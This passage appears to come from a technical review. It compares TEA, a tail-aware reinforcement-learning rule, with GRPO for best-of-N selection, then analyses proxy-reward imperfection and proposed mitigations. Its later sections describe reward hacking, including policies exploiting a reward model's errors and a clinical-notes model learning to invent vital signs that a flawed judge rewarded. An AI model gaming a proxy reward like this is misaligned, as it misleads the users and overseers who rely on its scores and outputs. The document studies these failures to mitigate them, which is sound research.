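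Combining the two improvements might help more than either alone. TEA keeps the scale of the reward model, so prompts with widely spread rewards still have more influence on its updates. Dividing TEA's weights by the group's standard deviation would remove this imbalance, but Li and colleagues did not test that version. Rescaling does not help every rule much, however. The best-of-32 rule and the rule from Ousherovitch and Tewari both rescale but gained only 0.04 and 0.33 points over GRPO at N = 128.

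The shared KL coefficient also complicates the comparison. With a reward standard deviation of about 4.6, typical advantages are about 1 for GRPO-Z, 4.6 for GRPO and 15 for TEA, so the same penalty restrains GRPO-Z most and TEA least. This can't fully explain the results, because GRPO scored below both of the others even though its advantages are between theirs in size. A fairer test would tune the penalty and learning rate for each rule, or compare the trained models at equal KL divergence.

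### A higher curve or a steeper one

In the main experiment, TEA raised the whole best-of-N curve, including the mean reward, without making it steeper than GRPO's. From N = 1 to N = 256, TEA's score rose by 14.2 points, compared with 14.4 for GRPO. Because the tail surrogate gives extra weight to spread, one might have expected a steeper curve and a lower average reward.

Fitting V_N = μ + c_N σ to the scores at N = 16 and N = 256 gives a σ of about 4.6 for both models, and a μ of 0.28 for GRPO and 1.78 for TEA. Under the Gaussian model, nearly all of the gain came from moving the upper tail to higher rewards, and none from widening it.

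GRPO trains for the mean, but its objective also includes a KL penalty, and it may not have reached its optimum. This could explain why TEA had a higher mean. Ousherovitch and Tewari saw a similar result in the easier of their two protein tasks, where ordinary training settled on a safe but mediocre kind of protein. Ordinary training averaged 3.18 for a single sample, while their rule for N = 8 averaged 9.82.

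Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO in four other settings, changing one component at a time:

- **Prompts:** HH-helpful, a set of prompts from Anthropic's helpful-dialogue data.
- **Reward model:** a Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, used for both training and testing.
- **Larger policy:** Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights.
- **Different model family:** Qwen3-4B.

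The scores in these settings have different scales, so the table also gives TEA's gain at N = 128 in units of σ, with σ estimated from GRPO's scores at N = 16 and N = 256.

| Setting | Gain at N = 1 | Gain at N = 128 | Gain at N = 128, in σ | Rise from N = 1 to 256, GRPO | Rise from N = 1 to 256, TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1.71 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| HH-helpful | 0.98 | 1.82 | 0.34 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
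| Qwen3-8B reward model | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.26 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 3.54 | 1.10 | 9.4 | 12.2 |

The curve is steeper under TEA in three of the five settings, and the difference is by far the largest on Qwen3-4B. Even there, TEA's lead grows mostly at small N, from 0.80 points at N = 1 to 3.20 at N = 32, and then only to 3.54 at N = 256. Between N = 128 and N = 256, each model gains 0.76 points.

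The gain with the Qwen3-8B reward model is the weakest. Li and colleagues point out that this model's scores have a different scale, but even in units of σ the gain is only a third of that in the main experiment. At N = 256, its interval (−0.005 to 0.405) includes zero. None of the four additional settings included GRPO-Z, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the tail model rather than from rescaling alone.

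### Training with fewer responses

To test TEA under budget mismatch, Li and colleagues trained it and GRPO with 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt and tested them with up to 512. The table gives TEA's gain over GRPO at the same m.

| m | Gain at N = 128 | Gain at N = 256 | Gain at N = 512 | Prompts won at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 60% |
| 32 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 62% |
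| 64 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 70% |

With m = 16, TEA fits each tail to only four scores, yet it still beat GRPO at N = 512, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.21 for the difference. Its best-of-128 score was 13.25. With four times as many training responses, GRPO reached only 12.15 and GRPO-Z scored about the same as TEA.

This works surprisingly well, given that the worst case is much less favourable. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* that, for tasks with a finite number of states and actions, finding a nearly optimal policy for the best of K attempts can take about K times as many samples as finding one for the mean. A large payoff can be too rare to matter for the mean but common enough to matter for the best of K attempts, so its probability has to be estimated much more precisely. A Gaussian tail rules out such isolated payoffs,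 because the frequency of exceptional responses can then be estimated from the ordinary good ones.

More training responses did not always raise the score. At N = 128, TEA scored 13.86 with m = 32 but 13.72 with m = 64, and GRPO's score fell from 12.47 to 12.15. Larger groups give less noisy updates, so these drops probably come from chance differences between runs or in the choice of checkpoint.

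### The target N is a tuning parameter

If the surrogate worked exactly as derived, a system that returns the best of 512 samples would do best with a target N of 512. Li and colleagues tested this with m = 64.

| Target N in training | Gain over GRPO at N = 128 | Gain over GRPO at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 256 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 512 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

A target of 128 was best at every N that Li and colleagues tested, including 512. With either of the higher targets, TEA would have scored below GRPO-Z at N = 128. They attribute the decline at higher targets to a trade-off between bias and variance in small groups. They conclude that the target controls how strongly training emphasises the tail, and that developers should not simply set it to the deployment budget.

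But a decline of four fifths in the gain is hard to explain this way, because changing the target from 128 to 512 barely changes the advantages. The constant c̃_N rises from 2.69 to 3.60. For Gaussian rewards, the share of responses with positive weight falls from 6.6% to 5.5%, the weights grow by about 22% overall, and the correlation between the two sets of weights is above 0.99. Chance differences between runs may account for much of the decline. If so, they could also have affected the main result.

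The direction of the main result is more certain than its size. TEA beat GRPO at N = 128 in all seven pairs of runs that used the default target, across three training budgets and four other settings. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. There is no comparable set of runs for TEA against GRPO-Z.

### Agreement with the best-of-128 gradient

In a separate test, Li and colleagues measured the update itself, before any training. They took 512 responses per prompt from the untrained 1B model and treated their scores as the complete reward distribution, which let them calculate the best-of-128 advantage of every response without assuming a Gaussian tail. They then compared the resulting gradient with the one each rule produces from m responses, over the 61 million parameters in the model's last block of layers.

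They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They averaged the results over 32 prompts and five random seeds.

| Advantage rule | m = 16 | m = 32 | m = 64 | m = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| TEA | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Winner's lead over runner-up | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Ousherovitch and Tewari | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
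| Best-of-k gradient, k = m/2 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Chow and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

TEA's update is closest to the best-of-128 gradient at every m, although at m = 16 it is only slightly closer than the rule that rewards the winner's lead over the runner-up. This is the most direct evidence that the tail model works as designed.

However, better alignment does not guarantee a better trained model. On a single prompt, GRPO-Z divides all the advantages by the same number, so its update points in the same direction as the GRPO update and has the same low similarity to the best-of-128 gradient. Yet after training, GRPO-Z scored higher at N = 128 than every rule in this table except TEA. The balance between prompts appears to matter a great deal, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison cannot measure it.

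### Comparisons by a language-model judge

All the results so far rely on the reward model that also guided training. As a partial check, Li and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, to compare the responses that best-of-N selected from two trained models. They gave it one response from each model, in random order and without indicating which method had produced which response. They told it to consider correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, among other qualities, rather than length.

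The judge preferred TEA in all 15 comparisons, each covering 250 prompts, with win rates from 54% to 64%. In the main experiment at N = 128, TEA won 60.8% of prompts against GRPO and 54.4% against GRPO-Z. A method has to win about 141 of the 250 prompts for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. TEA won 136 against GRPO-Z, and 137 against GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B, so neither result is conclusive.

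The judge also preferred TEA to GRPO less often than the reward scores would predict. If the scores measured preferences accurately, TEA's win rate under the Bradley–Terry formula would be roughly 68% in the main experiment and 72% on Qwen3-4B, after allowing for variation in the score differences. The judge's rates were 60.8% and 57.6%. Qwen3-4B had by far the largest gain in reward but one of the smaller win rates, so part of that gain may be specific to the reward model.

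### Missing tests and later work

Li and colleagues scored each trained model only with the reward model that had guided its training. When they switched to the Qwen3-8B reward model, they used it for both training and testing. They could easily have scored the main experiment's responses with this second reward model too. That check matters because a score can keep rising after quality has started to fall, as Schweisthal and colleagues found on school mathematics problems.

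The experiments also go up to only 8 billion parameters and cover only open-ended instructions, with no mathematics or programming tasks whose answers a program can check. All the TEA runs used α = 0.25, so the best tail fraction for training is unknown.

No other group appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. At least two rival methods have been published since Li and colleagues' paper in May, but neither was compared with TEA. Takashiro and colleagues published their centred best-of-k rule in June. In their mathematics tests, GRPO remained competitive when only a few attempts were allowed, but the new rule overtook it when the number of attempts was moderate or large.

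Ramasubramanian and colleagues then introduced Tail-Likelihood training in September, which needs neither a target N nor a Gaussian tail. One of their tests used text mazes, with partial credit for getting closer to the exit and the full reward of 1 only for a shortest path. They started from models that found a shortest path in between 0.01% and 1% of attempts, and trained with 16 attempts per maze. At the low end of the range, GRPO failed to learn reliably, while Tail-Likelihood succeeded. With better starting models, the two methods differed little.

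The maze task would be a demanding test for TEA. Its rewards are continuous enough to fit a tail, but they cannot exceed 1, so a Gaussian extrapolation would become less accurate as the model improved.

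## When the reward is an imperfect measure of quality

A reward model's score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the score is meant to measure, such as an answer's correctness or usefulness. Best-of-N selects for the proxy reward and TEA trains for it, so a higher V_N helps the user only if the true reward rises too.

### Jointly Gaussian proxy and true rewards

Suppose that, over the responses to one prompt, the proxy and true rewards have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ. The proxy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the true reward has mean μ_true and standard deviation σ_true. Among responses with proxy reward R, the average true reward is then

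μ_true + ρ σ_true (R − μ)/σ.

Best-of-N chooses by proxy reward alone, so the same line applies to the winner. The winner's proxy reward is on average c_N standard deviations above the mean, and therefore

expected true reward of the winner = μ_true + ρ c_N σ_true.

Imperfect scoring multiplies the gain by ρ. While ρ is positive, more responses always help on average, and the gain never reverses.

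The proxy score can still greatly overstate the improvement. Suppose it equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian error, with σ_true = 3 and an error standard deviation of 4. Then σ = 5 and ρ = 0.6.

| N | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.15 | 1.85 | 3.29 |
| 16 | 8.83 | 3.18 | 5.65 |
| 128 | 12.97 | 4.67 | 8.30 |
| 1024 | 16.24 | 5.85 | 10.39 |

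At every N, only ρ² = 36% of the gain in score is a gain in quality. A perfect scorer would need 10 or 11 responses to match the gain in quality that this scorer gets from best-of-128. If score and quality are jointly Gaussian, the scorer puts a random pair of responses in the wrong order with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which is 30% here, but expected quality still increases with N.

### Real declines in true reward

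In practice the true reward sometimes falls as N grows, which is called reward hacking or reward-model overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), Gao and colleagues observed that quality can degrade as a policy optimised for a proxy moves further from its starting point.

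Later experiments have found large declines in the accuracy of best-of-N itself. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with the OASST reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On the harder reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

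A joint Gaussian with positive ρ cannot produce such a decline, but scoring errors with a heavy tail can, and so can scores that vary more among bad responses than among good ones.

### Heavy-tailed error

Let the true reward be standard normal with density φ, and let the proxy again add independent error, with density g. Among responses with score r, the density of the true reward at t is proportional to φ(t) g(r − t). The shape of g therefore determines how high the true reward tends to be when the score is high.

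If the error is exponential with standard deviation 1, g(r − t) is proportional to e^t. Multiplying φ(t) by e^t moves the average true reward to 1 for every r. As N grows, the score keeps rising but the true gain levels off at one standard deviation.

If the error has a power-law tail with κ = 3, g(r − t) is proportional to (r − t)^(−4). For large r this hardly depends on t, and the average true reward is about 4/r, so a higher winning score indicates lower quality. If the error exceeds x with probability x^(−3) for x ≥ 1, the true gain is 0.50 at N = 2, about 0.37 at N = 1000 and about 0.09 at N = 64,000. Gaussian error with the same variance would give a gain of 2.45 at N = 1000.

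*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, argues that a KL penalty does not solve this problem in training. Moving a probability of 10/r onto responses that score near r raises the mean score by about 10 points for any large r. The KL divergence this adds shrinks roughly like (log r)/r, so a policy can raise its score a lot with very little divergence and almost no change in true reward.

Yano and colleagues reply that a heavy tail in the scores is not harmful in itself, because accuracy keeps improving with N if the correct responses have the heavier tail. Power-law error also seems unlikely to explain most real declines. Independent power-law error would give the scores a power-law tail too, but Kwa and colleagues found reward-model scores consistent with light tails.

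### The contest between correct and incorrect responses

Light-tailed scores can still mislead if their spread depends on whether the response is correct. On a problem with a checkable answer, best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response outscores every incorrect one. Yano and colleagues analyse this comparison for Gaussian scores, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct responses and μ_w and σ_w for incorrect ones.

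Going from one response to two improves accuracy if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time, which for Gaussians means μ_c > μ_w. At large N the group with the wider spread wins, even if its mean is lower. This gives four patterns of accuracy:

| | σ_c > σ_w | σ_c < σ_w |
|---|---|---|
| μ_c > μ_w | Rises towards 100% | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| μ_c < μ_w | Falls, then rises towards 100% | Falls towards 0% |

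Yano and colleagues identify reward hacking with the top right pattern. Their rough estimate of the turning point, introduced earlier for any two groups, becomes

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For a gap of 1.5 between the means and 0.5 between the standard deviations, n* = exp(2.25/0.5) = exp(4.5), or about 90 responses.

The next table gives the exact accuracy for σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.5 when half of all responses are correct.

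| N | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 8 | 76% |
| 32 | 74% |
| 90 | 70% |
| 128 | 68% |
| 1024 | 51% |
| 4096 | 37% |

Accuracy peaks near N = 10, and incorrect responses start to be selected more than half the time when N is just above 1,000. Here n* falls between these two values. Yano and colleagues report good agreement between n* and the best N in their simulations, so how closely n* matches the best N evidently depends on the parameters.

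Even when the correct responses have the wider spread, the failure rate falls slowly with N if the scorer is imperfect. With a perfect checker, it falls exponentially with N. With Gaussian scores, it falls roughly like N^(−(s² − 1)), where s = σ_c/σ_w, ignoring factors that change more slowly. For s = 1.2, reducing the failure rate to a tenth takes nearly 200 times as many responses.

### How often incorrect scores vary more

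Yano and colleagues looked for these patterns in the full dataset behind their distribution tests, which contains 2,878 problem–generator pairs from mathematics, formal proof and programming. Each pair consists of a problem and the language model that answered it.

The paper gives average statistics for six reward models on three combinations of dataset and generator, for a total of 18 comparisons. Correct responses had the higher mean reward in all 18, and incorrect responses had the larger variance in 16. Of the individual problem instances, 71% showed both patterns.

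Under the Gaussian model, accuracy on all of those instances would eventually fall to zero. But average accuracy was still rising at N = 8192 for all four reward models with published figures. With the smallest Skywork model, for example, it rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8192. Many of the turning points may lie at larger N than anyone would use. The variances are also a weak guide to the extreme tails, because they describe the whole distribution and an ordinary Gaussian fits the scores on most of these problems poorly.

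### Stopping early

A developer does not know which responses are correct, so Yano and colleagues compute n* from the two-Gaussian mixture described earlier, in which the higher-mean component stands in for the correct responses. From the 32nd response on, if the lower-mean component has the larger standard deviation, their rule stops sampling once the number of responses reaches n*. Otherwise, sampling continues to the planned budget.

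The table gives accuracy for a planned budget of 8,192 responses. The "hacking" columns cover only problems where reward hacking occurred. RB2 is a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward model | All, full budget | All, early stop | Hacking, full budget | Hacking, early stop | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
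| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

The rule mainly saves computation. It raises accuracy on the hacking problems, but recovers less than half of the accuracy lost after the peak. With these four reward models, accuracy on those problems was between 16% and 25% at N = 32, so stopping at N = 32 on all of them would have worked better than the rule. However, it is difficult to tell in advance which problems they are.

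The rule can also stop too soon. If incorrect responses have the higher mean and the narrower spread, the rule treats them as the correct ones and stops before accuracy recovers. This combination occurred in 1.4% of instances. Requiring a gap of at least one point between the two means would reduce that to 0.4%, and the rule would still cover 57% of instances. The rule has no obvious counterpart for open-ended requests, whose responses do not divide into correct and incorrect.

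### What worst-case theory implies for plain best-of-N

Developers could respond to these declines by replacing best-of-N with a more cautious rule, as Huang and colleagues argued in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). They assumed only that the reward model's mean squared error is small over the policy's ordinary responses. In the worst case, that error is concentrated on the rare, high-scoring responses that best-of-N finds. They proved that a rule that penalizes unlikely responses is then optimal for the expected true reward, while best-of-N is not.

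Sriraman and Block note that in practice, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly outperformed that rule. They explain this by measuring success differently. Their measure is the win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a random response from the policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error ε by how often it orders two random responses wrongly. Compared with any other policy, the shortfall in best-of-N's win rate is at most a constant times

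N ε log(1/ε) + a coverage term.

The first part grows with N because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely, so an error in its score can count up to N times as much. The coverage term measures how much the other policy relies on responses that the sampled model rarely produces, and it shrinks as N grows.

Sriraman and Block prove that no other way of selecting from the same scored samples has a worst case that is better by more than a logarithmic factor. Their conclusion differs from Huang and colleagues' because a rare, extremely valuable response can change the average reward a lot but hardly changes the win rate.

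This supports best-of-N with a tuned N, but it is weak support for N = 128. If the scorer misorders 1% of pairs, the first part of the bound exceeds 1 at N = 22, even with a constant of 1. A win rate can't fall short by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative there. The bound can also be far too pessimistic, since the jointly Gaussian scorer above misorders 30% of pairs and never causes a decline.

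To prevent declines at large N, Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from the top N/M instead of the single best, for example one of the top 32 when N = 1024 and M = 32. Their results are theoretical. The bound then contains M in place of N, plus a term of order 1/N, so extra responses no longer increase the risk. But M needs tuning just as N did, and they expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline at large N is not a concern.

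### Smoothed and tail-adaptive selection

Soft best-of-N also makes selection less extreme. It picks response i with probability proportional to e^(R_i/λ), where R_i is the response's score. Raising the temperature λ weakens the score's influence, moving from ordinary best-of-N when λ is very small to a nearly random choice when λ is very large.

Aminian and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and B, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the policy is at most

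log( N / (1 + (N − 1) e^(−B/λ)) ).

This stays below B/λ however large N is, so the temperature limits how far selection can move from ordinary responses. Their analysis and experiments indicate that smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor.

With enough responses, soft best-of-N also approximates the policy with the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between soft best-of-N and that policy is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N. At N = 128 the bound is 0.01 for λ = 0.5 but 43 for λ = 0.1, so it is informative only when λ is large enough to make selection fairly gentle. The result also covers only the proxy reward, not the quality that the reward is meant to measure.

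Hsu and colleagues adapt the strength of selection to each prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, gives a response with reward R the weight

[1 + (a − 1)R/λ]^(1/(a − 1)),

where a lies between 1 and 2. As a approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-N. At a = 2 it is linear and much more cautious. With λ = 0.1, a response scoring 1.0 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential weight, 2.9 times at a = 1.5, and 1.8 times at a = 2.

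The method sets a = 1 + h/(h + h_0), where h is the tail index and h_0 is its median over prompts. The index is large when many responses score close to the ceiling. The method selects aggressively when high scores are rare, in order to find them, and less aggressively when they are common, because picking the very highest then adds little reward and more risk.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three small language models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with a fourth on general instructions, using up to 1,024 responses. True reward eventually fell with both plain and soft best-of-N, so smoothing alone did not fully solve the problem. The linear rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided it and reached a higher true reward than the linear rule. Hsu and colleagues warn that estimates of h are noisy below about 50 responses, and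 that the formula for a is a heuristic.

### Pessimistic selection

Smoothing treats all responses with the same score alike. Yu and colleagues instead lower the score of responses that look unfamiliar, on the grounds that a reward model is least reliable there. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual ones, so its squared prediction error serves as a measure of uncertainty. Selection then uses

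score − λ × prediction error,

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. The approach reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards prediction error to encourage exploration.

The network trained only on GSM8K prompts. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
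| Familiarity only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduces the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, and reduces it somewhat on MATH-500. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model entirely worked best, which means that much of the benefit there came from discarding a bad reward model.

Predicting random features instead of the reward model's own features worked much worse, with a best accuracy of 74.9% on GSM8K at N = 512. A larger predictor did slightly worse than a small one, apparently because it also learned to reproduce the features of unusual responses. In the paper's example, the penalty rejects a wrong answer that also ignores the required format, so part of the gain may come from better formatting, which matters when a program checks the answers.

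Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model with linear rewards, the response their method picks has a higher true reward than the one best-of-N picks, by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log N). The proof requires strong conditions on the rewards and the predictor. A familiarity penalty could also reject excellent responses because they are unusual, a risk that matters more for creative work than for school mathematics.

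### Training can increase error instead of quality

Training changes the policy, so it can also change the correlation between score and quality. The Gaussian surrogate μ + c_N σ increases with the spread of the proxy reward. If the error is independent of the true reward, σ² is the sum of their variances, and increasing either variance by the same amount raises the surrogate equally. But the gain in true reward is c_N σ_true²/σ, which rises with the variance of the true reward and falls with the variance of the error.

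The table starts from the earlier example, with a true variance of 9 and an error variance of 16, and adds 20 to one of the two variances. The means stay the same, and N = 128.

| Policy | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.97 | 4.67 |
| True variance raised by 20 | 17.41 | 11.22 |
| Error variance raised by 20 | 17.41 | 3.48 |

The surrogate has the same value in the last two rows, so training on it cannot distinguish them. A policy might reach the last row by adopting styles that the reward model scores erratically. Training on the mean does not reward this if the errors average zero, though it can still favor responses that the reward model consistently overrates. TEA shares the problem because it rewards a higher tail mean and a wider tail. The exact best-of-k gradients share it too, because they credit a high score regardless of its source.

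Li and colleagues did not test for this effect. To separate the two variances, they would have needed to compare scores with an independent measure of quality across many responses to the same prompt. In their main experiment σ barely changed, so a larger error variance is unlikely to explain TEA's gain there. On Qwen3-4B, it could explain both the steeper best-of-N curve and the judge's unexpectedly weak preference for TEA, but so could other causes. A direct test would measure the correlation between score and quality on each prompt before and after training, and check whether TEA lowers it more than GRPO does.

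Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *How to post-train on a surrogate*: ordinary post-training amplifies a judge's rare errors. They trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes, using a language model as the judge. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Before training, they had another model revise the judge's instructions using eight notes with reference ratings. When those notes came from the untrained model, they rarely exposed the error, and the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training, while the quality rating fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

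Their remedy, envelope sampling, chooses notes for rating from the outputs of a model already trained on the faulty judge, giving extra weight to rarer outputs. With eight notes chosen this way, the share of generated notes with three or more invented vital signs fell to 1.0%, and quality rose slightly, to 0.658. The reference ratings came from a stronger language model, not from physicians. The method might also correct a reward model before TEA training, because both best-of-N and TEA favour high-scoring errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues did not test it with a best-of-N objective.
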